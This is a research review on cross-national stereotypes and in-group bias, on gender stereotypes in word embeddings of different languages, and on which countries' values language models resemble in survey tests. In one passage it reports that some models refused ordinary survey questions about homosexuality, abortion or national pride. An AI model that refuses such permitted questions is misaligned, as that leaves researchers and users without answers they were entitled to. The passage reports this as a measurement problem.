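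Reaction-time tests, which don't rely on what students say about themselves, support part of the pattern. The Implicit Association Test measures whether people pair science words more quickly with male words than with female ones. Nosek and colleagues found the expected link between science and men in about 70% of more than half a million tests from 34 countries (*National differences in gender–science stereotypes predict national sex differences*, 2009). Across 50 countries, Breda and colleagues' index correlates at 0.64 with national results on this kind of test.

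*Women's Representation in Science Predicts National Gender-Science Stereotypes* (Miller, Eagly and Linn, 2015) uses data from 350,000 people in 66 nations. The stereotype linking science with men was weaker where more women studied science, which fits the theory about jobs. But it was often strong in Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway, and Miller said that Scandinavian nations generally had stronger stereotypes than the United States, according to PsyPost's *Gender science stereotypes persist across the world*. The participants were volunteers who found the tests online, so they may not represent their countries.

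The same reversal appears for other stereotypes. The economist Clotilde Napp, one of Breda's co-authors, found that people in richer countries more strongly associate men with careers and women with family (PsyPost, *Economic development strengthens gender stereotypes on career and family, study finds*). *Study of 500,000 students indicates stereotypes associating men with talent are stronger* (Manis, 2022) describes a similar result for the stereotype that men are more talented.

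Not all the evidence points this way. Cvencek and colleagues (2025) tested 2,756 primary-school children in five countries and found that girls linked maths with boys more strongly where gender inequality was greater. Five countries are too few to overturn results from 64, but the children were younger, and the stereotype grew with age. *Catching up with wonderful women* (2017) also reports that the tendency to rate women more positively than men overall is smaller in more egalitarian societies.

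Scientific American's *Countries with Less Gender Equity Have More Women in STEM* objects that the usual index of gender equality tracks pay, political representation and health, but not the discrimination that women expect in a particular subject. A country could score well on that index even if women avoid its physics departments because they rightly expect discrimination there. This objection weakens the claim that women in equal countries are simply following their interests, but not the finding that stereotypes about maths are stronger in those countries.

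### Preference for one's own group

People also tend to favour members of their own group, even when the group is trivial. In minimal-group experiments, researchers divide strangers by something like which of two painters they prefer, then ask them to share out points or money. Participants usually give more to their own group.

Individualism could either strengthen or weaken people's bias towards their own groups. Collectivists might favour their groups more because they have closer ties to them. But people in individualist societies might be keener to identify with any available group because their existing ties are looser.

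*Is in-group bias culture-dependent?* (Fischer and Derham, 2016) combined 269 samples from 18 societies, with 21,266 participants. Some samples came from minimal-group experiments and others from studies of real groups. The average in-group bias was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35, a moderate effect.

Uncertainty avoidance predicted the size of the bias, but Hofstede's individualism did not. Uncertainty avoidance is how far a society relies on rules and structure to avoid unclear situations. A 50-point difference in it went with a difference of about 0.2 in bias, compared with an average bias of 0.37. Fischer and Derham explain this by arguing that belonging to a group gives people a sense of who they are and how to behave, which matters more to people who dislike uncertainty.

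Bias towards real groups, but not artificial ones, was also stronger in societies with low autonomy, Schwartz's counterpart to individualism. The equivalent test with Hofstede's individualism showed no association. With several value scores tested across only 18 societies, the autonomy result could easily be due to chance.

Even uncertainty avoidance explained only about 2% of all the variation in bias. Differences between societies made up 8.75% of the variation, and the status and type of the groups accounted for 71% of that. Uncertainty avoidance explained 79% of the remaining variation between societies.

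Countries in the same zone also differed. The American average (0.46) was twice the British one (0.23), and these two averages are the most reliable because the two countries supplied more than half of the samples. The difference may be due as much to which experiments researchers ran in each country as to the people themselves, a risk in any analysis that pools old experiments.

In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) had 18,411 people across 42 nations play the same game. Each participant made 12 decisions, with a different partner each time. In every round, a player had ten units of money and chose how many to give to the partner, who received double that amount. Both players end up with 20 if they give everything and 10 if they keep everything. A player who keeps everything while the partner gives everything gets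 30, so players have a reason to be selfish.

Sometimes participants knew whether their partner was from their own country or another one, and sometimes they didn't know the partner's country. They gave compatriots 0.22 standard deviations more on average. This preference was statistically clear in 39 of the 42 nations and was in the same direction in the other three. Most people played for imaginary money, but using real money in Brazil, India and Poland made no difference to the result.

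The size of this preference had little to do with culture. Romano and colleagues sorted the nations into ten cultural groups and found the preference in all of them, and its size differed no more between culturally distant countries than between close ones. Religion, the rule of law and the historical burden of disease did not predict its size either. Across the 28 nations that also have a usable individualism score in Kosakowska-Berezecka and colleagues' table, the correlation between that score and Romano's effect sizes is only about 0.13, which could easily be chance. Differences between nations made up about 1% of the variation in the preference, and the rest was between people in the same nation.

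Overall generosity did follow national values. People in nations with more individualistic and self-expression values gave more to their partners, regardless of the partners' nationality, and the further apart two countries were culturally, the more they differed in how much their people gave. Americans gave 48% of their units on average and Japanese participants gave 34%, yet the two nations favoured compatriots to a similar degree (0.23 and 0.16). A researcher who looked only at how people treated foreigners could therefore mistake low generosity for prejudice.

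The two studies also differ on which countries are most biased. Canada is near the bottom of Fischer and Derham's list and near the top of Romano's, and across the 16 countries in both, the figures correlate at about 0.19. Some of this difference is noise, since Fischer and Derham had only two samples each from several countries. But countries may not have a general level of own-group preference that holds across groups and tasks.

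Neither study measured hostility well. Fischer and Derham left out ratings of dislike for other groups where they could, and players in Romano's game could not harm anyone. These results are therefore compatible with the high correlations between survival values and not wanting foreigners as neighbours, since favouring compatriots in a game is different from rejecting foreign neighbours.

### Attitudes to older people

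There is less evidence on age. *Cross-Cultural Comparisons in Implicit and Explicit Age Bias* (Ackerman and Chopik, 2021) analysed data from 911,982 people in 68 countries. People in collectivist countries showed less implicit and explicit bias against older people and felt more warmly towards them.

The sample is large, but half of the countries had fewer than 426 participants, the average age was 27, and the participants spoke English. A young English-speaking volunteer in Vietnam may not have typical Vietnamese views about old people.

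Other researchers have found more negative attitudes towards old people in East Asia, particularly where the population is ageing fast. The psychologists Michael North and Susan Fiske have suggested that rapid ageing strains society, which could turn people against the old even in cultures that traditionally respect them. Japan and Nigeria are both less individualist than the United States but have very different proportions of old people, so a comparison based on individualism alone could mislead.

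### Which biases follow values

The belief that men are more agentic and women more communal is close to universal, and so is a mild preference for compatriots over foreigners. National values may slightly affect the strength of the communal stereotype, but they don't affect the preference for compatriots.

As expected, beliefs that rank men above women have more support in countries nearer the survival end of the map. Stereotypes about what suits each sex often show the opposite pattern. Based on Breda and colleagues' results, if we knew only that the Netherlands is more individualist than Kazakhstan, we should expect Dutch teenagers to show the stronger stereotype about maths. Bias against older people may also be stronger in individualist countries, but this is much less certain.

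A single scale from prejudiced to tolerant countries would therefore get several of these biases wrong. A language model that expressed every stereotype more strongly when answering as someone from a traditional country would also get them wrong. Its answers would match people's on whether men make better leaders, but its maths stereotype would probably vary across countries in the opposite direction to people's.

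## Gender stereotypes in the text of different countries

A language model could learn national differences in stereotypes from its training text. Suppose American writers mention women mostly in connection with children and weddings, and Bangladeshi writers do so less. The American part of the training text would then contain a stronger stereotype. For the model's answers to differ by country, it would also have to keep the two patterns separate instead of blending them.

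Most of the evidence on differences between texts comes from word embeddings, a technique older and much simpler than chatbots.

### Measuring a stereotype in text

A word embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, calculated from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines* describes each list as a point in a space of 300 dimensions, where words with similar meanings are close together. "Dog" is nearer to "cat" than to "banana" because people write about dogs and cats in similar ways. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two points lie in the same direction from the origin and 0 when their directions are at right angles.

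In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) used these similarities to build the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It adapts the Implicit Association Test by replacing people's reaction times with similarity between words. It compares lists of words because any single word may have several meanings.

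To test whether a text links men with careers and women with family, the WEAT needs male words (X), female words (Y), career words (A) and family words (B). Each male or female word w gets a score:

s(w) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B

The stereotype score is then:

GS = average of s(w) over X − average of s(w) over Y

Here is an example with invented similarities and only two words in each list.

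| Word | "salary" | "office" | "home" | "wedding" | s(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.32 − 0.24 = 0.08 |
| man | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.28 − 0.24 = 0.04 |
| she | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 − 0.30 = −0.04 |
| woman | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.24 − 0.32 = −0.08 |

The male words average 0.06 and the female words −0.06, so GS = 0.12. Dividing GS by the standard deviation of the four s(w) values (0.063) gives an effect size of 1.90, close to the maximum of 2. A score of zero would mean only that male and female words lean equally towards careers or family on average, and both could still lean strongly towards family.

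In English web text, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were, with an effect size of 1.50, and that European American names were more strongly associated with it than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41. They warn against comparing these numbers directly with people's results on the Implicit Association Test, because a word embedding combines many people's writing and can't be used to measure how individuals vary. Researchers can still check whether speakers of languages with higher text scores also have higher test scores.

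### Stronger stereotypes in individualist countries' text

Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, compared embeddings from 82 language editions of Wikipedia and from 75 languages in Common Crawl, a collection of text from the public web. She tested three associations:

- men with careers and women with family
- men with maths and women with liberal arts
- men with science and women with arts

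She took the English word lists from the Implicit Association Test and translated them with Google Translate. Most languages showed all three stereotypes, but the average effect sizes in Wikipedia were modest, from 0.35 for careers to 0.57 for maths. In some languages the association was reversed.

Napp then matched each language to the country whose residents contribute most to its Wikipedia edition. She had both Hofstede's individualism score and national income for 63 cases. The table combines the two text sources and shows how many standard deviations the stereotype score rose for each standard deviation increase in individualism or income.

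| Stereotype | Individualism | National income |
|---|---|---|
| All three combined | 0.665 | 0.538 |
| Career–family | 0.630 | 0.507 |
| Maths–liberal arts | 0.372 | 0.297 |
| Science–arts | 0.462 | 0.389 |

Individualism alone accounted for 44% of the variation in the combined score, and income alone for 29%. When Napp analyzed both together, the effect of individualism barely changed and income no longer had a detectable effect.

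The career–family score was 0.042 for the United States and −0.003 for Bangladesh. In the American text, every career word except "business" was closer to male words, and every family word except "relatives" was closer to female words. "Career" and "salary" had the strongest male association. In the Bangladeshi text, both sets of words were nearly balanced between male and female words.

These results agree with Breda and colleagues' finding that the maths stereotype is stronger in individualist countries, although the method is completely different. They also fit the gender-equality paradox, since stereotype scores were higher where people held more egalitarian views about women in politics, education and jobs. Adjusting for individualism or income mostly removed this link.

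Napp suggests several explanations. One is that people in free and prosperous countries see a woman's decision to stay at home as her own preference, while people elsewhere see it as obedience to a rule. Another is Cuddy's theory that men get credit for whatever a culture values. If so, one would expect male words to lean further towards careers in more individualist countries, but they did not detectably do so. Female words did shift in those countries, leaning further away from careers and towards family.

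### Do the speakers share the stereotype?

Text might contain a stereotype that its readers and writers don't have. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) compared career–family scores in 25 languages with Implicit Association Test results from 656,636 people in countries where those languages dominate.

Speakers of languages with stronger gender stereotypes in their text tended to have stronger implicit associations. The correlation was 0.48 for Wikipedia text and 0.50 for film and television subtitles, which were available for 20 languages. Because some Wikipedia articles are translations, Lewis and Lupyan also tried using only articles originally written in each language, and the correlation rose to 0.60. These figures are imprecise because there are so few languages. The 95% interval for the 0.48 correlation is 0.11 to 0.74.

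Participants took the test in English, even if it wasn't their first language. That probably made a link with their native language harder to find, so the result is a little more impressive. But the text scores did not reliably correlate with how strongly people said they associated men with careers. The evidence therefore connects text with quick associations, not with stated beliefs.

Lewis and Lupyan interpret the link slightly differently. Kish (2020) reports in *Language May Undermine Women in Science and Tech* that Lupyan thinks the link's persistence under various controls suggests that language influences people. Lewis stresses in Scientific American's *How Dozens of Languages Help Build Gender Stereotypes* that the two researchers have no strong evidence of cause and effect. The dispute matters less for language models, because they are trained on text that contains the stereotypes,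 whether that text shapes people's stereotypes or merely reflects them.

### A language is not a country

Napp's method matches each language to one country. A single Spanish score covers Spain, Mexico and Colombia, which belong to two different zones on the map. The "American" score comes from English text from all over the world, and the Bengali text used for Bangladesh includes writing by many people in India. Napp's results held when she averaged the countries behind each language, weighted by their contributions, and when she kept only languages where one country contributed more than half. These checks reduce the problem, but they can't reveal differences between countries that share a language.

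Lewis and Lupyan trained separate embeddings on British and American English and compared them with results from 31 tests of implicit associations, on pairs such as money and love or tradition and progress. Associations that were stronger in American text also tended to be stronger among American participants, with a modest correlation of about 0.3. So text can reflect national differences within one language, although most of these tests were not about social groups.

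In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2026) trained a separate embedding for each of 99 countries, using English-language tweets from 2018. Their results suggest that stereotypes about work are weaker in more equal countries, which is nearly the opposite of Napp's finding. Workplace words were closer to female words in countries where women held more of the professional and technical jobs (R² = 0.27). Childcare words were less strongly associated with women where women's enrolment in higher education was closer to men's or above it (R² = 0.24).

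The two studies don't contradict each other outright, because Friedman and colleagues compared the tweets with gender gaps, not individualism. People who tweet in English from Vietnam or Brazil are also hardly typical of those countries. Friedman and colleagues used a fifth of the countries to choose the most useful words, then included those countries in the final test, which makes the links to gender gaps look somewhat stronger than they are. But because all the tweets were in English, they didn't have to translate word lists, which is the weakest part of Napp's method. Running Napp's career–family test on these tweets would show how much of the disagreement comes from the text rather than the test.

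### Translation, grammar and kinds of text

Bad translation makes a word list partly random, which should push its score toward zero. If Google Translate works worse for the languages of poorer, more collectivist countries, their text would seem less stereotyped even if it wasn't.

*Global Voices, Local Biases* (Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to worry that translation errors distort measured bias. Native speakers corrected Google's translations of the WEAT lists into 24 languages, and the corrected lists more often produced larger effects. In German, however, a significant gender bias disappeared when the researchers used the corrected lists together with gendered forms and extra local words.

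Translation probably doesn't explain all of Napp's result. The link with individualism also appeared among the OECD countries, which are mostly rich and whose languages tend to have good machine translation. Lewis and Lupyan got nearly all their translations from native speakers and still found stronger career stereotypes in the languages of richer countries, with a correlation of 0.58. With a different set of career and family words, though, Napp's estimate for individualism in Wikipedia fell from 0.56 to 0.35.

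Grammatical gender can also distort the scores. It varies between languages, so the word for "sun" is feminine in German but masculine in Spanish. A masculine noun often appears beside masculine articles and adjectives, which can lead a model to associate the noun with words such as "he" even if people don't associate the thing it names with men. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) reports that this effect is stronger than the career–family stereotype. Napp's results held after she adjusted for how gendered each language is. Lewis and Lupyan avoided the problem by comparing masculine forms with male words and feminine forms with female words. They also found no difference in implicit associations between speakers of languages with and without grammatical gender.

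Even within one language, the score depends on where the text comes from. Napp's combined scores from Wikipedia and Common Crawl correlate at only 0.59, and the science scores correlate at 0.42. The Common Crawl score correlates at least as strongly with individualism (0.66) as with the Wikipedia score. If the errors in these scores are random, the true link with individualism is stronger than the measured one. But an error that affects both sources, such as poor translation, could produce the same pattern.

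The kind of text a model is trained on may affect its measured bias as much as the country the text comes from. BehnamGhader (2022), in *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages*, studied separate English, Greek and Persian versions of BERT, an early language model from Google. She suggests that the non-English versions had higher measured bias because their training text included more material written by ordinary internet users. If so, comparing a model trained mainly on encyclopedia articles in one language with a model trained mainly on forum posts in another would reveal little about national values.

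### Related languages

Treating 63 languages as 63 separate cases has the same weakness as treating countries that way. Lewis and Lupyan's 25 languages belong to only eight families and include close relatives such as Danish, Norwegian and Swedish.

Napp adjusted for continent and language family, which is more than most researchers do. But when Claessens and colleagues simulated data with strong shared ancestry, adjusting for language family still gave false relationships in 32% of cases, hardly better than making no adjustment. They also found that individualism clusters among nations with related languages. When they re-examined published correlations with better controls, some shrank by as much as half. Halving Napp's 0.665 would still leave a link, but a much weaker one of about 0.33.

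### From separate texts to one model

Each of Napp's embeddings was trained on a single language, so the English text could not affect the Bengali scores. A modern chatbot is trained on many languages at once, so associations from one could carry over to another.

Mukherjee and colleagues found some differences between older multilingual and single-language models. In Thai, DistilmBERT, a small model trained on 104 languages, linked flowers with pleasantness and insects with unpleasantness, while a model trained only on Thai showed the reverse. In Tagalog, a single-language model associated maths with women, but the same tendency in a multilingual model was too weak to distinguish from chance. In Chinese, which has far more training text, the two kinds of model gave mostly similar results. Multilingual models may therefore be more likely to preserve national patterns in languages with more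 training text.

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, traced the answers of OLMo-7B, a generative model whose training data is public, back to its training text. They asked the model to complete English sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures would probably eat or wear. About 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothes came from associations memorised from the training text, such as miso soup with Japan. For cultures that the text seldom mentioned, the model had memorised few such items or none. It often named common items such as chicken and T-shirts, or items from better-known cultures, such as kimonos for Koreans.

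A model can learn national differences from text, but it learns them unevenly. Food and clothing are easier to trace to a culture than stereotypes are, because a word such as "kimono" identifies its culture almost by itself, while a bias about women and careers is spread over millions of ordinary sentences. Developers also train chatbots to avoid stereotypes after the models have learned from this text, which could hide a difference between American and Bangladeshi text even if the model had learned it perfectly.

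## The values models express when no country is mentioned

Few people name their country when they ask a chatbot a question, so they usually get the model's default answer, the one it gives when the prompt mentions no country or culture. To find out whose values these answers resemble, researchers ask a model survey questions and look for the populations that answer most similarly.

### Early comparisons with nations

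Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, asked one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey, 1,000 times each. They compared its answers on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and then to those of a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were furthest from those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

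The more culturally distant a nation was from the United States, the less GPT's answers resembled that nation's average answers (a correlation of −0.70 across 49 nations, using Muthukrishna and colleagues' measure of cultural distance). The resemblance was stronger for nations with higher income per head (0.85) and for those where a larger share of people use the internet (0.69).

GPT also resembled people in rich Western countries on a test of thinking style. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", people can pair hair with beard because both belong to the same category, or hair with shampoo because people use them together. GPT paired words by category about as often as people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland do.

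But even the population most similar to a model may not be very similar to it. When Atari and colleagues reduced the survey answers to their main components, GPT was an outlier among all the human populations on the third and fourth.

"Western" may also be the wrong word for what the countries closest to the models have in common. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Instruct with 64 countries and territories on 47 questions about social values. They scored each country separately on how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) it was. National income was the strongest predictor of closeness to the model. Being Western also predicted closeness, but education, industrialisation and democracy had no detectable effect once the analysis included income and being Western. The model's answers were fairly close to those of people in East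 Asia and Russia.

Atari and colleagues think the most likely cause is the training text, because people in WEIRD countries write so much of it. Qi and colleagues found partial support for this. Internet freedom accounted for some of the link between a country's wealth and how close its values are to the model's, but the share of people online did not. The text may not be the whole explanation, because companies also train their models on people's ratings of answers and towards values the companies choose, as Anthropic does with Claude's constitution.

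### What happened when Tao and colleagues named a country

Tao and colleagues placed their five OpenAI models on the Inglehart–Welzel map by asking each to answer as "an average human being". They repeated this with nine other descriptions, such as "typical person" and "world citizen", for every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-4o's average position was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5-turbo's was 0.24 from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. All five models were on the self-expression side of the map. They varied more on traditional versus secular-rational values, but showed no trend from older to newer models.

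In the second half of the study, Tao and colleagues asked each model to answer as someone born and living in each of the 107 countries and territories. They then measured how far each answer was from that country's real position.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries for which naming helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
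| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

Naming the country brought the values a model expressed closer to that country's values for 71–81% of countries, depending on the model. For the other 19–29%, the distance stayed the same or grew. With GPT-4o, the distance to Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, while the distance to Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43 and the distance to Switzerland rose from 0.45 to 2.48.

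This is partly arithmetic, since a model already 0.20 from Finland can hardly get closer. But the distance of 2.43 when the prompt mentions Finland is well above GPT-4o's average error of 1.57. The model's answers were close to Finland's only when the prompt didn't mention Finland, so that closeness can't have come from knowing how Finns answer.

### Models from other countries

All five of those models came from one American company. In August 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the default test with twelve models, including five made wholly or partly in China. The table shows their positions with the neutral prompt, on a map where average scores are at (0.38, −0.01).

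| Model | Where its developer is based | Self-expression | Secular-rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Llama3.1-8B | United States | no position | no position |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
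| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| AceGPT-7B | Saudi Arabia and China | no position | no position |

All ten models with a position on the map are in its self-expression half, including the four Chinese ones. They vary widely on the other dimension, from −1.72 on the traditional side to 3.96 on the secular-rational side.

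The Chinese models average 2.80 on self-expression values, slightly below the other six models' 3.09. On secular-rational values, the Chinese models average 1.92 and the others −0.29. China differs from the United States in the same direction, but the gap between the two groups of models depends on the two smallest Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B, from the same company and model family, scores −0.60. A developer's nationality can't explain a gap of more than four units between its own models.

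The two models without a position refused some of the questions. Llama3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any wording, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the question about pride in its nationality. When Nguyen and Ahmad replaced AceGPT's missing answer with the middle of the scale, the model landed near East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. This is weak evidence about AceGPT, because one answer was invented and the test was entirely in English. Refusals also matter beyond these two models, because models tend to refuse the questions on which countries differ most.

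The nearest cultural zone also varies by model. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Google's Gemma-4-31B was asked to answer as a typical human, its answers fell in Catholic Europe. The tendency towards self-expression has now appeared in models from several companies and countries, but the results showing a position near Protestant Europe or the English-speaking countries come from particular GPT models.

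### How much of a position is noise

A model's position also depends on how researchers phrase the questions. Nguyen and Ahmad asked models the same ten questions in three tones. The neutral version asked the model to respond, the friendly one invited it to share its honest thoughts, and the combative one told it to be direct. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units but Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. Compared with the neutral tone, the friendly and combative tones both tended to push models further towards self-expression and secular-rational values.

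To judge whether such shifts matter, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model m and question q:

NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation:

- σ_seed is how much the model's answer varies when researchers repeat the identical prompt ten times.
- σ_prompt is how much it varies across 30 wordings, made from three tones and ten descriptions of the respondent.
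- σ_culture is how much the models' average answers to that question differ from each other.

For GPT-4o on abortion, the two kinds of noise were 1.03 and 0.98 points on the ten-point scale, and the models' averages differed by 1.46 points. The ratio of noise to signal is (1.03 + 0.98) / 1.46 = 1.38, so the noise is larger. Noise exceeded signal for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that Nguyen and Ahmad could score, or 42%. It did so on nine of ten questions for Yi-6B, six for GPT-4o, two for GPT-4o-mini and none for Qwen2.5-3B.

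The formula's weakness is that its signal term, σ_culture, measures the spread between models and contains no information about countries. Models that agree with each other therefore get bad scores even if their shared position is well measured.

Suppose twelve models all rate homosexuality about 9 out of 10, their averages differ by only 0.3, and each model's own answers vary by 0.4. The ratio of the variation within models to the difference between them is 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33, which counts as a failure. Yet all twelve are clearly far from a country whose average is 2. If national averages have a standard deviation of 2 points, dividing the 0.4 by that figure instead gives 0.2.

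The ratio therefore tests whether researchers can distinguish one model's values from another's, not whether they can distinguish a model's values from Jordan's. This is why Nguyen and Ahmad could find so much noise and still confirm that every model with a position leans towards self-expression. Their results are a good reason to distrust a claim that one model has Dutch values and another Finnish ones, but a much weaker reason to doubt that both models' values are far from Jordan's.

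Adding the two kinds of noise also makes the ratio a rather strict test. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. For GPT-4o on abortion, this gives 1.42 / 1.46 = 0.97, which passes. About a dozen of the 49 failures would pass this way. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the simple sum as an upper limit on the noise.

Some of the instability is also smaller than it sounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, but even a one-point change counted. The standard deviation was 1.23 points on a ten-point scale.

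### Results that depend on the format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had already found similar problems with larger models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They asked the models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered, and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

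That benchmark of 0.114 is fairly easy to exceed. The questions had four options, so one step is a third of the scale, and a model exceeds the benchmark if its answers move one step in the same direction on slightly more than a third of the questions. Still, to say which country a model resembles, a researcher has to detect differences of this size, and the format alone can produce them.

The question format can even create or remove an apparent social bias. Other researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others, based on questions that forced it to choose. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. GPT-4o again ranked the countries when it had no neutral option, but chose "no preference" for every pair when that option was available.

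This doesn't prove the model is unbiased. A person with a mild preference for compatriots might also choose the neutral answer when it is available, and a forced choice could reveal a weak but real preference. But a ranking that disappears when the model is allowed not to rank is poor evidence of a strong preference between nationalities.

Khan and colleagues also tested preferences indirectly, by having models rate job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in two opposite styles, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking the models to explain themselves before rating a letter changed their preference between long-term and short-term styles a great deal, but hardly affected their preference on power distance. So a result that holds after rewording on one value dimension may not hold on another.

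A model that matches Americans on one dimension, such as individualism, may not match them on the others. Khan and colleagues had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire for 65 countries and grouped the countries by their scores. Groupings based on one or two of the six dimensions agreed with the grouping based on all six barely better than chance. The same was true of groupings based on people's real scores, so the pattern is not unique to models.

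### Chinese and American models

*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) compares two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 70B, with two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B. It concludes that the two groups reflect the values of the countries that developed them, which would be surprising if every model leaned the same way.

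The study used 281 statements from Kialo, a debate website, instead of survey questions. One example was "Unpaid internships should be banned". Models from the same four families first judged which of Hofstede's dimensions each statement concerned, and in which direction. Four human annotators checked a sample and accepted about 95% of the relevance judgements. Each tested model then weighed the arguments and agreed or disagreed with the statements, and its answers gave it a score from −2 to 2 on each dimension. The American models tended to agree that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree. Disagreement with this statement counts as greater acceptance of unequal power.

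On all six dimensions, the American and Chinese models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do. But for this comparison, Negru and colleagues kept only the statements on which the two groups of models responded differently, and then rescaled the scores from 0 to 100.

Dropping the statements that Chinese and American models answer identically keeps the direction of the difference between them but makes it look larger. Suppose the two groups respond identically to 90 of 100 statements, and the Chinese models take the more hierarchical side on seven of the other ten. If the more hierarchical response scores 1 and the other −1, the Chinese models average 0.4 on those ten statements and the American models −0.4, a gap of 0.8. Over all 100 statements the gap is 0.08, a tenth as large.

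Negru and colleagues also published each model's scores on all the relevant statements. The table gives these scores when each model answers in its developer's main language, along with the average for each pair.

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | American average | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 | Chinese average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.31 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.24 |
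| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Masculinity | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.46 | −0.55 | 0.00 | −0.28 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.30 | −0.11 | −0.48 | −0.30 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | −0.16 | 0.11 | −0.70 | −0.30 |

The American and Chinese averages still differ in the expected direction on five dimensions and are practically equal on uncertainty avoidance. But on every dimension, the gap between GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 is larger than the gap between the two averages.

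Most of the resemblance to China comes from Qwen2.5. On all six dimensions, it differs from the American average in the same direction as Chinese people do, while DeepSeek-R1 differs in the opposite direction on four. Negru and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek may reflect another side of Chinese culture, or that its developers had international users in mind. But two models per country are too few to distinguish a national pattern from the characteristics of one model.

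*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten American models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, and ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Ernie 4.5. The models answered a questionnaire about moral concerns such as loyalty, authority and purity, as well as 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable.

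Haslett and colleagues used cosine similarity, the measure described earlier for word embeddings, to compare each model's answers with those of thousands of individual Americans and Chinese people. They first adjusted for the general tendency to give high or low ratings, so the comparison depended on which items a respondent rated above others. For the comparison with Chinese people, they used the models' answers in Chinese, which should, if anything, have favoured a match with China.

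On both questionnaires, every model's answers were closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's. On the World Values Survey questions, similarity to Americans exceeded similarity to Chinese people by 0.30 on average. This gap was only slightly larger for models from American developers (about 0.315) than for those from Chinese developers (about 0.285). On the moral questionnaire, the developer's country made no detectable difference to the gap.

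The moral questionnaire can make a respondent look American when they aren't, which weakens its part of the result. Even the average answers of Chinese people were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. However, the tilt toward Americans was much larger for each of the 20 models, and the World Values Survey questions don't have this problem. The comparison using those questions covers 15 models because the other five refused to answer some of them.

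The two findings are compatible. Suppose Americans score 80 on some scale and Chinese people 30, while American models score 78 and Chinese models 74. The Chinese models differ from the American ones in the same direction as the two populations differ, but all the models are still much closer to Americans. Negru and colleagues measured the equivalent of the four-point gap between the models and magnified it, while Haslett and colleagues measured how far every model was from each population.

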